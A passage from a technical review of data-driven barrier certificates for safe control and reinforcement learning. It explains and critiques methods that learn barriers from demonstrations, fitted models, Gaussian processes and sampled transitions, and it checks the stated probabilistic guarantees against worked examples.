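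Yang and Sibai trace some of these failures to the invented labels. In the running example, a demonstrator who follows the policy a = −0.2x picks −0.1 at x = 0.5. The action +0.1 is unlikely there and, without noise, leads to 0.6. The method therefore labels 0.6 unsafe, although the demonstrator may have passed through it safely many times. Yang and Sibai expect this problem to matter less in high-dimensional spaces, where recorded states lie further apart. The method of Lindemann and colleagues instead labels the states at the edge of the data as unsafe. On the pendulum, its edge detector wrongly classified states near the goal as edge states.

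The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and it used only 60 demonstrations to train the quadrotor barriers. Castañeda and colleagues had used 5,000 short runs for their room and 450 for their corridor. The results show that invented labels can fail badly on small data sets, but not how they would perform on large ones.

The rival method also uses a controller that pursues the expert's goal without regard for safety. States that this controller visits but the expert avoids are presumably unsafe. The collision rate was 0.2% on the pendulum and 17.1% on the quadrotor, or 9.3% with a slower version of the training. If the expert avoids a state for some other reason, the method wrongly counts it as unsafe. The results are also highly sensitive to the cut-off between safe and unsafe, and a developer who tunes the cut-off by collision rate needs a way to detect collisions.

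The most recent of these methods needs neither the expert's actions nor a safety-blind controller. In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) train h to be positive on the expert's states and negative on those of a robot that is learning to imitate the expert. They assume that everything the learner does is unsafe, which they call a simplifying assumption. This assumption becomes less true as the learner improves, and if the imitation were perfect, the same states would be labeled both safe and unsafe. In their maze experiment, they trained with horizontal walls in varying positions and added a vertical wall for the test. They report that the learned barrier handles unsafe states that the expert data do not contain.

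### Whether the requirement has only moved

The main objection is that a cost signal is just an unsafe set that the certifier queries one state at a time. In the running example, the simulator can assign a cost to each step with |x| above 2 only because somebody programmed that rule. Singh and Easwaran acknowledge in a footnote about their navigation task that the simulator uses the unsafe region to generate the costs, though the algorithm is not given that region. Safe data can also depend on such a rule. Castañeda and colleagues generated random runs of a robot in a room and kept only those in which it neither hit the obstacle nor left the room.

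The objection is logically correct. The same runs are safe under a limit of 2 and may be unsafe under a limit of 1, so somebody has to supply the limit. Singh and Easwaran write that their approach needs no prior knowledge of the unsafe states, which is true of the algorithm, but the whole procedure still needs that knowledge. Castañeda and colleagues are more explicit that the demonstrator, who is responsible for the data, decides what counts as safe.

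Judging the states a system visits can take far less work than describing all bad states beforehand. The corridor data contain 450 runs of 100 images each. A person could judge whether the car was touching a wall in each of the 45,000 images, but could not write the rule in terms of pixels. Tailgating is also easier to recognise than to define. Judging visited states saves work wherever a person or a sensor can recognise a harm that nobody can define, but not in benchmarks like the car on the hill, where the programmer needs the complete rule anyway to write the cost function.

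Costs from sampled runs are easier to obtain than a complete rule for which states are unsafe, but they let the certifier check h only on the states that those runs reached. With the complete rule, it can prove that h is negative on every unsafe state.

Observed costs can miss a harm that no run has yet shown. In the running example with the limit at 2, one candidate barrier is h = 3 − |x|. Its region, from −3 to 3, is invariant. No run passes 1.5, so every cost is zero and the costs give no reason to reject h, even though a third of its region is unsafe. A certifier who knows the limit would reject h without any runs. The ceiling of 0.0046 from a thousand clean runs is still correct for new runs from the same starts, but an engineer who restarts the system at 2.5, because h is positive there, has already broken the limit.

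This gap partly closes if the simulator can return the cost of any state, even one that no run has reached. Checking twelve states drawn at random from the region would then find an unsafe one with a probability above 99%. If only a thousandth of the region were unsafe, reaching the same probability would take about 4,600 states.

The rule itself can also omit a harm. Suppose a cable tears when |x| passes 1.2, and nobody has thought of this. The list of unsafe states, the membership test and the cost function all omit the cable because the same people wrote them with the same knowledge, so all three allow the region from −1.5 to 1.5. A thousand runs of 20 steps will almost certainly keep |x| below 1.2, so a person labelling the runs would not see the cable tear. After it had torn once, that person could recognise the harm, but a programmed cost function could not.

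Safe data can give a better result here because any state outside the data counts as unsafe by default. With the equations known, as in Robey and colleagues' method, certification would correctly fail, because pushes can carry the system out to nearly 1.5 and the recorded states therefore do not form an invariant region. But certification would also fail if there were no cable, even though the policy would then be safe.

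This default does not protect against harm that arises in familiar-looking situations. Just before a child runs out from behind a parked bus, the car's camera shows a parked bus, as it did on every safe trip past one. A barrier learned from those trips is positive in that situation, so it classifies the situation as safe.

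## Certificates built on an estimate of the dynamics

A certifier who lacks the equations of motion can try to recover them from data. This indirect route estimates how the system moves, bounds the error of the estimate, and then looks for a barrier that meets the step condition for every system within that error. If the true system is among them, the barrier is valid for it, and the certifier never needs to know which one it is. (The next section covers methods that never fit a model.)

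### What an error in the model costs

Suppose the certifier knows that the running example has the form x' = kx + w with |w| at most 0.3, and has estimated k as 0.8 with an error of at most 0.05. The interval from −R to R is invariant if R is at least 0.3/(1 − k), by the same calculation as for k = 0.8. Since the true k could be as high as 0.85, the barrier must also work for that value, which raises the smallest R from 1.5 to 0.3/0.15 = 2.

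An error of about 6% in k therefore makes the smallest interval that can be certified a third larger, which brings it exactly to the limit. With an error of 0.06, the interval would have to reach 2.14. No certificate could then cover all the candidates, because one of them is unsafe, even though the actual system is as safe as before. With an error of 0.2, k could be 1, and no bounded interval would be invariant.

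Ordinary regression on one long run needs about 960 transitions to estimate k to within ±0.05 with 99% confidence. Halving the error takes about 3,800 transitions and shrinks the interval to 1.71.

With 99% confidence over the data, no run that starts between −2 and 2 ever leaves that interval. The guarantee has no violation probability ε because the proof covers every run once k is in the stated range. A thousand runs without a violation would only bound ε by 0.0046, and only for starts drawn from the same distribution. The guarantee here is stronger because it uses two assumptions in addition to the data, that the system is linear and that the push never exceeds 0.3.

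That addition can be false. Suppose the trained network has a fault and outputs a = +0.2x instead of −0.2x whenever |x| is above 1.2. The closed-loop system there is x' = 1.2x + w, which takes x from 1.9 to 2.28 on average, so the interval from −2 to 2 is not invariant. A thousand runs of 20 steps from the usual starts will almost certainly stay below 1.2. They fit k = 0.8 just as well as before, and the regression still gives 99% confidence, which allows for unlucky data but not for an equation of the wrong form.

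*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions on the unknown dynamics. This is too strong for a fixed policy, since runs without a violation bound ε without any such assumption. It holds for claims about states that the data never reached, and a barrier region usually contains many such states.

### CRABS: barrier, model and policy trained together

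Luo and Ma designed CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL) to train a policy without a single accident along the way. It starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and then repeats four steps:

1. Collect runs inside the current barrier region.
2. Refit the model of the dynamics.
3. Train h for the current policy and model.
4. Improve the policy, subject to the step condition for h.

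For each state and action, the model returns a set of possible next states. Luo and Ma call the model calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. The step condition requires h ≥ 0 at every state in the set.

The user has to supply the unsafe set, which CRABS builds into the formula for h:

h(x) = 1 − softplus(f(x) − f(x₀)) − U(x)

Here f is a neural network, x₀ is the start, and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. U is a hand-written function that is above 1 on unsafe states and close to 0 on typical safe ones. For any f, h is negative on every unsafe state and about 1 − ln 2 = 0.31 at the start, so training only has to deal with the step condition. A search program finds the states in the region whose predicted successors have the lowest h, and training then adjusts f to raise those values.

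During exploration, CRABS samples random variations of the policy's action and uses one only if the predicted next states stay in the region. Otherwise it falls back on the certified policy.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS four times on each of four simulated tasks, which involved a pendulum or a pole on a cart and had two to four state variables. CRABS had no safety violations, while the rival methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simple pendulum. A variant of CRABS that used a fixed, hand-made h instead of learning one had many violations.

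The weak point is the calibration assumption. CRABS trains several networks on the same data from different random initial weights, and uses their mean predictions, one per network, as the set of possible next states. The true next state will almost never be exactly one of these few points, so the assumption, read literally, is false almost everywhere. In one dimension this is harmless if the predictions fall on both sides of the true state, because any interval that contains them also contains the true state. It becomes a problem when all the networks err in the same direction, as they might in the faulty example, where the training data would include no state beyond 1.2.

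Luo and Ma call the ensemble a heuristic and describe theoretically sound calibration as an open question. They also say they do not aim for end-to-end formal guarantees, partly because the search for the worst state can miss it. They expect an inaccurate model to shrink the region. This holds if the model's sets of next states widen as its errors grow, but if the sets stay narrow despite large errors, the region can grow instead. CRABS's barriers have worked well on small tasks, but they carry no probabilistic guarantee.

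### Gaussian processes: a probability for the model error

Gaussian-process regression predicts the value of an unknown function at any state, together with a standard deviation. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two states should agree. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows with distance from it.

Turning the standard deviation into a bound that holds at every state requires a limit on how complicated the unknown function can be. The theory assumes that the function belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm measures how much weight a function needs. Given a bound on the norm, there is a multiplier m such that, with confidence 1−β, the function lies within m standard deviations of the prediction at every state. *Learning Safe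 Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) adopts this assumption on the grounds that the worst-case model error is impossible to estimate in general.

Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, combined such a bound with a barrier. They assume a continuous-time system in which the effect of the control input is known but the rest of the dynamics is not. At every state, there must be one control value that keeps the system from crossing the barrier for every model error within the margin. Using 35 noisy measurements of a jet-engine model and an error margin of ±0.05, they found a quadratic barrier and a matching controller. They report a probability of at least 0.9839 that a run from the starting set never enters the unsafe set.

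This figure does not come from their theorem, in which the multiplier is

m = √(2‖f‖² + 300γ ln³((N+1)/β)),

where ‖f‖ is the norm, N the number of measurements, and γ the information gain, a measure of how much N measurements can reveal about the function. Jagtap and colleagues call the norm and γ hard to compute. But even with a norm of 0 and γ = 1, the formula gives m ≈ 420 for their 35 samples and β ≈ 0.008 per component. Their largest standard deviation is 0.036, so the margin would be about ±15, three hundred times the one they used.

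They instead estimated the probability by simulating a million random realisations, but did not specify what they redrew in each one. The true function is fixed, so its error is either within 0.05 everywhere or not. If the realisations are functions drawn from the fitted Gaussian process, 0.9839 is the probability of an error within 0.05 everywhere under that process, and it is only as reliable as the process.

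*Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates* (Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues, 2024) certifies a whole set of control choices. It assumes a known noise distribution and a given safe set. The algorithm divides the safe set into cells and the controls into intervals. For each combination, it uses the Gaussian process, its error bound and the noise distribution to bound the probability of moving to every other cell. A linear program then finds a stochastic barrier B that is constant on each cell and satisfies the growth condition for all transition probabilities within those bounds. If the exit bound B(x₀) + cT is above the target, the algorithm removes the combination with the largest expected growth in B and solves again.

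The target was a probability of at most 0.0001 of leaving the safe set within 100 steps. For a linear test system, the algorithm kept 88.8% of the possible actions when it learned the model from 500 samples and 91.2% with 2,000, compared with 93.6% when it was given the equations, so model error excluded few additional actions. In a simplified car model, the share rose from 39.5% with 500 samples to 49.5% with 1,500. None of the 1,000 simulated runs with actions picked at random from those permitted left the safe set, but that is far too few runs to confirm a probability of 0.0001.

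This guarantee also combines the chance that the Gaussian-process bound is wrong with the noise in the transition probabilities, so the final figure does not separate confidence in the bound from the exit probability. The noise is drawn anew at every step, but if the bound is wrong for the data set at hand, it is wrong in every run, and the exit probability could be far above 0.0001 for as long as the certificate is in use.

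A more basic problem is that the assumption is false in all three tests. Both papers use the squared-exponential kernel, a bell-shaped curve, in their experiments. Its RKHS contains no polynomial other than zero, including on a bounded region such as the interval from −2 to 2, so even the function 0.8x has an infinite norm. The jet-engine equations are polynomials, Mazouz and colleagues' first system is linear, and their car model contains a linear term. Jagtap and colleagues infer the assumption from the continuity of their functions, but continuity only ensures that members of the RKHS can approximate those functions arbitrarily closely. If a function is outside the RKHS, the norms of these approximations grow without limit as they get closer to it.

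The bound can hold in practice even when an assumption behind it is false. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) reports a test on a random polynomial system with 50 observations and three kernels. The model was misspecified, but the error bound held for all three kernels, and every computed set lay inside the true safe set. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one system, and checking it required the true equations.

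### Sampling whole models

Often a certifier cannot observe the full state. Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) handle this case for systems with noiseless dynamics and noisy measurements in *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*. They assume that the dynamics are polynomial, with a known form and unknown parameters. They also assume a prior, a probability distribution from which the true parameters and initial state were drawn.

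Bayes' rule combines the prior with the measurements into a posterior distribution, which gives more weight to parameters that explain the data well. The posterior has no usable formula here, so a program samples from it. The program proposes parameters and an initial state, simulates the run they imply, compares it with the measurements, and accepts or rejects the proposal accordingly. Successive samples resemble each other, so the program discards 150 between every two it keeps.

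Each sample is a complete candidate system. Lefringhausen and colleagues use 696 of them to compute a single polynomial h that meets the step condition for all 696 and whose region lies inside a given allowed region. They then check h on 232 fresh samples. If h passes every check, they conclude with 99.9% confidence that the region is invariant for the true system with probability at least 95%.

The remaining 5% is a violation probability over systems, an upper bound on the share of posterior models for which the region is not invariant. The theorem assumes that the true system is another draw from the posterior. If the region is not invariant for the true system, the guarantee doesn't limit how often runs leave it. Drawing more posterior samples takes only computing time and would measure this share more precisely, but it adds no knowledge of the system.

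The test case was a two-variable model of a nerve cell with three unknown parameters, observed through 2,000 noisy measurements of one variable. In 50 repetitions with new data, the program always found a candidate. Of these, 36 passed the check, and all 36 were valid for the true system. When Lefringhausen and colleagues drew the samples from the prior instead, the program found no candidate in any repetition, because the sampled systems differed too much for one barrier to fit them all.

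The check is stricter than necessary. Because h is fixed before the fresh samples are drawn, the simple calculation with (1−ε)ᴺ applies, and 135 samples without a failure would support the same statement. With 232 samples, the Clopper–Pearson bound would allow two failures. Some of the 14 rejected candidates may therefore have met the 95% target.

The experiment does not test the prior, because the prior was centred almost exactly on the truth. The true parameters were 0.01, −0.005 and 0, and the prior had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.32. A broad but badly centred prior would probably do little damage, since 2,000 measurements can outweigh it. Assuming the wrong form of equation is worse. In the faulty version of the running example, a certifier who assumes x' = kx + w would obtain a posterior concentrated near k = 0.8. All 232 sampled systems would pass, and more runs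 from the same starts would make the samples even more alike. Lefringhausen and colleagues justify the prior by domain knowledge and earlier experiments, and recommend a more informative one when no barrier can be found. A more informative prior makes certificates easier to obtain but more dependent on the prior being right.

### Estimating only the barrier's next value

A stochastic barrier's growth condition depends on the dynamics only through the expected value of B(x'). *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) estimates this expectation with a conditional mean embedding, which needs no parametric model of the dynamics. The estimate is in effect a weighted average of B(x') over recorded transitions, with the most weight on those that began near the state and action in question. In the running example, suppose three recorded transitions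 from near x = 1 ended at 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0. With equal weights and B = x²/4, the estimate is 0.178, and the true expected value is 0.168.

B is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves centred on recorded states. The algorithm labels those states using a given unsafe set and fits B to the labels by regression. It then adds a margin for the estimation error to the growth allowance c. With B scaled so that its lowest value on unsafe states is 1, the exit probability over T steps is at most B(x₀) + cT, as before. The algorithm repeats this during policy training and corrects the policy's action when the system is in an unsafe state.

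Majumdar and colleagues report guaranteed safety probabilities for seven simulated tasks, from 0.572 for a car on a hill to 0.972 for an inverted pendulum. The probability for a humanoid with 376 state variables is 0.872. In tests after training, the policies for the five larger tasks had no safety costs and earned at least as much reward as four rival methods.

The published formulas do not support the guaranteed probabilities. The error margin is the RKHS norm of B multiplied by a factor, which is about 0.093 for the 2,000 transitions used in the larger tasks. This norm is at least as large as any value of B, so after the scaling it is at least 1. At the state where B is lowest, B cannot fall on average, so if the estimate is accurate there, c must be at least as large as the error margin. The bound then grows by at least 0.093 per step and exceeds 1 after eleven steps, whereas episodes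 in these tasks last up to 1,000 steps.

The reported figures are possible because the formula for c takes the minimum over all states. The growth condition must hold at every state, so the formula should take the maximum. With the maximum, a 95% guarantee over 1,000 steps would require more than ten billion transitions.

Two further steps are doubtful. The first is the stated confidence of 99.999%. The factor 0.093 appears to use a base-10 logarithm where the theorem needs a natural one, and with a natural logarithm the same factor gives a confidence of about 99.3%. The second is the theorem's error formula, which is a standard result for averaging many samples from one distribution, although here every state and action has its own distribution of next states. The formula depends only on the number of samples and the size of the kernel, so it gives the same error for the humanoid with 376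 variables as for the pendulum with four, and the same error far from the data as close to it.

Majumdar and colleagues write that if the kernel is too weak to represent the system, the guarantee holds for the best approximation of the dynamics and barrier within the RKHS. It carries over to the real system only with a bound on the distance between that system and the approximation, and the paper gives no such bound.

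### When the error bound is false

Without an error margin, a system may often leave its safe set. In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learned corrections to deliberately wrong models of a cart with a pole and of a quadrotor, then filtered the actions with a barrier for a predefined safe set. When they treated the learned model as exact, the cart stayed in the safe set for the whole run in 19% of 100 experiments, and the quadrotor in none. With a margin based on the model's recent errors, the figures rose to 100% and 98%. Most of the exits were slight. For the cart, the lowest value of h averaged −0.013, compared with h = 1 at the centre of the safe set.

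This margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the margin after each error that exceeds it and narrows it otherwise. The method needs no kernel norm, but it is designed to limit errors larger than the margin to about 2% of steps in the long run, which would allow about 20 of them in 1,000 steps. The 98% is therefore an observed result, which the method does not guarantee for a whole run. The margin also reflects errors only in states the system has visited.

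Evidence on wrong norm bounds comes from safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a system by trial and error and uses the same kind of Gaussian-process bound to try to avoid unsafe settings. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a norm bound that is too low can easily lead to safety violations, while one that is far too high widens the error margins so much that exploration stops. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the need for a known norm bound "a severe limitation" and concludes that algorithms relying on one cannot at present ensure safety in practice.

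The norm is difficult to estimate from data because the fitted function tends to have a lower norm than the true one. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points this out and derives an over-estimate with a statistical guarantee, but this can help only if the true norm is finite.

Even with a correct error bound, all four approaches need someone to specify an unsafe set, or else a safe or allowed region.

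A certifier with a restartable simulator can at least test the error bound in states that ordinary runs do not reach. In the faulty example, one step from x = 1.5 would probably reveal the fault, because the next state is at most 1.575 under every model with k between 0.75 and 0.85, while the faulty system exceeds that value with a probability of 87.5%. A fault confined to a narrow band of states would take many more restarts to find.

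## Certificates built directly on sampled transitions

The direct approach builds a certificate without a model of the dynamics. The step condition depends on the dynamics only through the next state x', so a certifier can check it on any observed transition from x to x'. Software searches for a function h that satisfies the condition at every recorded transition. The certifier still needs an argument about the unsampled states.

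In most of these methods, h is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as powers of the state variables. The software computes the m weights and the slack μ, which is the smallest number for which some choice of weights violates no sampled condition by more than μ. A negative μ means that every sampled condition holds with a margin.

### Three families of guarantee

Samari and colleagues sort the arguments about unsampled states into three families, which need different data:

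| Family | Data | What the certifier must know | Result for a system without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | One step from each of N independent random states | Nothing about the dynamics | With confidence 1−β, a new random state breaks the condition with probability at most ε |
| Lipschitz | One step from each point of a grid over the state space | A Lipschitz constant | The condition holds at every state |
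| Structural | Often a single run with varied actions | The form of the equations | The condition holds at every state |

The statistical and Lipschitz families need a system that can restart from any chosen state, so they suit simulators better than physical machines. A Lipschitz argument also works with random states in place of a grid. The guarantee then holds with confidence 1−β, because random states might leave a large gap, but it still doesn't involve ε.

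Knowing the structure of the dynamics can replace most of the data. Suppose the environment is known to be linear in the state and action, with no noise, and two steps have been recorded: from x = 1 with action −0.2 to 0.8, and from 0.8 with action 0.5 to 1.3. The policy a = −0.5x, which nobody has run, takes the action −0.5 at x = 1. Weighting the two recorded steps by 15/11 and −5/11 and adding them gives this state and action. Because the environment is linear, the same weighted sum of the recorded next states gives the policy's next state, 0.5, so the closed-loop system is x' = 0.5x.

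For larger linear systems, the run needs at least as many steps as state and action variables combined, and the actions must vary enough to make the steps linearly independent. Samari and colleagues call this a direct method because it never estimates the equations separately. But data that meet these conditions determine the equations completely, so the certificate depends on the assumed form of the equations just as much as one built on a fitted model.

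### Filling the gaps with a Lipschitz constant

The running example shows how gaps between grid points loosen the bound on the exit probability. Suppose the certifier can measure the expected one-step growth of the stochastic barrier B = x²/4 exactly at each grid point. That growth is 0.0075 − 0.09x², which changes by at most 0.36 per unit of x between −2 and 2. With 40 evenly spaced points, every state is within 0.05 of a grid point, so the growth between points can be up to 0.018 higher than at the nearest point. The allowance c rises from 0.0075 to about 0.025, and the bound over 20 steps rises from 0.16 to 0.52, compared with 0.20 for 400 points.

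The figure of 0.36 comes from the equation, which the certifier does not have. The faulty policy of the previous section pushes the wrong way beyond |x| = 1.2, so the next state jumps at that threshold and no Lipschitz constant exists. A grid over the whole interval would reveal that fault, but it would miss one that fits between two neighbouring grid points, which only a correct Lipschitz constant rules out.

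Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates*, use random states instead of a grid, and Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, develop the method at greater length. They require every sampled condition to hold with a margin, here called s. The proof combines a statistical bound with the Lipschitz constant L:

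1. Suppose the condition fails at some state.
2. Then it cannot hold with margin s anywhere within a distance s/L of that state.
3. These nearby states form a ball, whose share of an n-dimensional state space is roughly (s/L)ⁿ.
4. With enough samples, the statistical bound shows with confidence 1−β that the margin is missing on a smaller share than this.
5. So no such ball exists, and the condition holds everywhere.

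The statistical bound must therefore reach a violation probability of (s/L)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Take s/L = 0.1, a barrier with ten parameters and β = 0.001. The number of sampled states,

N = (2/(s/L)ⁿ) × (ln(1/β) + 10),

is about 3,400 for n = 2, 340,000 for n = 4 and 3×10¹¹ for n = 10. The longer paper calculates the ball's share more carefully, because a ball centred on a corner of the state space lies mostly outside it. For a cube with sides of length 1, the three numbers rise to about 4,300, 1.1 million and 1.4×10¹⁴.

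Noise further multiplies the amount of data needed, because the growth condition concerns the expected value of B after one step. The certifier has to estimate that value by restarting the system from each sampled state many times. The first row below comes from the shorter paper and the others from the longer one.

| System | Sampled states × restarts | Transitions | Horizon | Certified safety (confidence) |
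|---|---|---|---|---|
| One heated room | 1,018,779 × 4,445 | 4.5 billion | 15 minutes | 90% (99%) |
| Three rooms | 6 million × 400 | 2.4 billion | 15 minutes | 80% (99%) |
| Car in a lane | 6 million × 3,000 | 18 billion | 0.3 seconds | 80% (90%) |
| One room, with a controller designed from the data | 1.5 million × 833,330 | 1.25 trillion | 5 hours | 80% (95%) |

In the three verification tests, the system has practically no chance of reaching the unsafe set. The heated room warms by at most about 0.7 degrees in 15 minutes, and the unsafe temperatures begin ten degrees above the warmest start. The car covers 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, and the unsafe part of the lane is at least 5.5 metres away. The three rooms have no heater and surroundings at 10°C, so they can only cool. Salamati and colleagues calculate that a barrier of the same form would certify 87.5% for them if the equations were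 known, so most of the shortfall from 100% comes from the barrier, not the sampling.

The certificate for the three rooms covers only part of the stated aim, which is to verify that each room stays between 17 and 29 degrees. A room that starts at 17 degrees drops below 17 in the first step, but the certificate does not cover this failure because the unsafe set contains only temperatures of 29 degrees and above.

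The Lipschitz constants are a more serious problem. For the heated room, the shorter paper derives L = 2,160 from assumed bounds on the dynamics and the barrier. Its formula for the ball's share leaves out the 13-degree width of the temperature range. The longer paper's formula raises the required margin from 0.03 to 0.39. The software achieved only 0.076, so this certificate does not meet the later criterion.

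The longer paper's experiments estimate L from data. They take the steepest slope between pairs of sampled points and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate to the steepest slope overall. The result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, and the stated confidence does not account for the chance that it is too low.

In the controller test, the estimated Lipschitz constant of 12 is far too low. The barrier is at most 1 for temperatures up to 23 degrees, where runs start, and at least 4,817 at 27 degrees, where the unsafe set begins, so it must rise by more than 1,200 per degree somewhere in between. The theorem requires a constant that covers the barrier itself as well as its expected growth. With L = 1,200, the required margin would be about 25 instead of 0.25, and the software achieved 0.41. Salamati and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs with the new controller,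 and all stayed safe, which is good evidence for the controller but does not depend on the barrier.

More samples do not always help. Salamati and colleagues also tried to certify 90% safety in the controller test, but the slack grew from −0.45 with a thousand sampled states to 2.09 with three million. A positive slack means that no barrier of the chosen form meets the conditions even at the sampled states, and further samples only add conditions. The remedy would be a different family of barriers or controllers.

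### One-step certification without a Lipschitz constant

The 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues does without the Lipschitz constant but proves only the weaker one-step guarantee from the first section. With confidence 1−β, the probability of leaving the safe set in one step is at most p for all but a fraction η of the set. The certifier needs only sampled transitions and a membership test for the safe set.

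Wu and colleagues use two sampling schemes. Paired sampling takes one step from each random state. Repeated sampling takes several steps from each state, with fresh noise every time, which requires a system that the certifier can reset to exactly the same state. They build three methods on these schemes:

- The paired test fits a barrier h to paired samples and accepts the system only if h(x') ≥ γh(x) for every sampled pair, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
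- The repeated test applies the same condition to repeated samples.
- The averaged method fits a stochastic barrier B to the average outcome from each state, and so gives each state its own bound on the exit probability.

For the paired test, the proof first bounds the probability that a random state and a random step together break the condition. If this probability is at most ηp, Markov's inequality gives the statement about η and p, as the first section shows. Because the software chooses h after seeing the samples, the bound must account for the variety of functions it could have chosen.

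If h is linear in its m weights, scenario optimisation provides such a bound (the next section explains the theorem). The number of samples must be at least

N = (2/(ηp)) × (ln(1/β) + m + 1).

For other families, Wu and colleagues use the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a family of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "x lies between a and b" have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points they cannot include the outer two and exclude the middle one. A family with a low VC dimension has little freedom to fit the samples by accident. If d is the VC dimension of the rules that say whether a transition breaks the condition, the bound is

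N = (5/(ηp)) × (ln(4/β) + d × ln(40/(ηp))).

With η = p = 0.05, β = 0.001 and m = 20, scenario optimisation requires about 22,300 samples, compared with about 423,000 for the VC bound with d = m + 1 = 21. However, the VC bound also allows barriers that are not linear in their weights, such as certain neural networks.

In the paired and repeated tests, however, the barrier is unnecessary. The function h is a fixed negative constant outside the safe set and can be any nonnegative polynomial inside it, so the software can always choose zero inside. The condition then holds for every sampled step that stays in the safe set, and it fails for any step that leaves, whichever polynomial is chosen. Both tests therefore accept a system exactly when no sampled step leaves the safe set.

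The answer does not depend on any fitted weights, so the simple calculation with (1−ε)ᴺ applies, with ε = ηp. About 2,760 paired samples without an exit support the same guarantee as the 22,300, whatever the number of state variables. Wu and colleagues' claim that their sample sizes do not depend on the dimension is true only for a fixed m. Their polynomials in these two tests have 2ⁿ weights for n variables, so the paired test uses 15,053 samples for two variables and 114,253 for seven.

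With the earlier faulty policy and a limit of 2, about one sampled step in six leaves the safe set, so the paired test would reject the system almost immediately. This is also a drawback, because the system would almost certainly be safe in 20-step runs from the usual starts.

Wu and colleagues argue for repeated sampling with a comparison at 1,000 states. With an exempt share of 20%, the safety probability is at least 80% with one step from each state and at least 96% with ten. But taking ten steps from each state uses ten times as many transitions, and the same number of transitions from 10,000 separate states would give about 98% in the paired test. Repeated sampling is worthwhile when reaching a new state is much harder than drawing new noise.

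### Results of the one-step methods

Wu and colleagues tried the methods on nine systems with two to seven variables, at 99.9999% confidence. With η and p at about 0.05, the paired and repeated tests accepted five systems. A conventional search that used the systems' equations found a barrier for only three of those five.

In one of the other two, some disturbances push the system out of the safe set, so no barrier can rule out every exit. Such disturbances are rare, and in a separate check of a million random states with a thousand steps from each, none of the billion steps left the set. A statistical method can therefore accept this system even though a worst-case method must reject it.

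The averaged method is the only one of the three in which the fitted barrier matters. It sets B to 1 outside the safe set and fits a polynomial inside. For all but the exempt share of states, the probability of leaving the safe set in the next step is at most B(x) + c, where c is the allowed growth. Because this bound varies with the state, the method can describe systems that the other two reject.

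One example is a predator-prey equation with strong noise. From a state near the edge of the safe set, the system stayed inside in 44% of simulated steps. The averaged method guaranteed a probability of at least 30%, while a stochastic barrier computed from the known equations guaranteed 0%. Near the centre, the barrier gave the higher guarantee, almost 100% compared with 97% for the averaged method. The barrier's bound holds at every state, but the averaged method's may fail on the exempt share of states. The averaged method used 631 steps from each of 27,164 states, or about 17 million transitions.

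Wu and colleagues also ran tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, where all three methods certified the built-in controller for keeping a car's speed between 20 and 60 km/h. Results were worse for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which had to follow another car at a distance of 5 to 15 metres, with a speed difference of at most 20 km/h, while the leading car's speed varied at random. The paired test failed even with η and p both at 0.5. The averaged method bounded the probability of leaving the safe set, but the bound averaged 16% for a single step.

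### Disputed steps in the statistics

Wu and colleagues question three steps in earlier work, two of which the first section mentioned. One is in a theorem from a 2020 paper by Xue, Zhang and colleagues, which used the same samples in an outer and an inner bound. Xue and Easwaran co-wrote both that paper and the correction by Wu and colleagues. The other is in a method that used the same β at several stages. Wu and colleagues suggest using confidence sequences there, which are statistical bounds that hold at all stages simultaneously.

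Their third objection concerns noise. Salamati and colleagues estimate the expected value of B after a step by averaging over many restarts, and they use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error. The inequality applies to one function at one state, chosen before anyone looks at the data. But the software uses the averages to choose B, and it favours functions whose averages happen to be low.

Suppose there were 1,000 candidate functions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a misleadingly low average. The chance that at least one had such an average would be over 99%, and the software would tend to pick that one. Wu and colleagues say only that the step needs "additional justification".

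Even for a fixed B, the proof has a gap because it requires the averages to be accurate at all sampled states at once. With a 0.5% chance of error at each state, Chebyshev's inequality would allow errors at about 30,000 of the six million states in the three-room test. A union bound over the states closes the gap, but with Chebyshev's inequality it would require six million times as many restarts per state. If B has a known maximum, Hoeffding's inequality requires far fewer, because the number of restarts grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

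The averaged method of Wu and colleagues avoids both problems. It treats each state and all its restarts as one sample, so the scenario bound covers the choice of B. The proof then applies Hoeffding's inequality to new restarts that had no influence on B.

### Whether one-step guarantees add up

Engineers usually need safety over more than one step. Wu and colleagues write that a user can reapply their guarantee at every time step, which yields "step-by-step safety assurances over extended horizons". This can go wrong, as a simple system shows.

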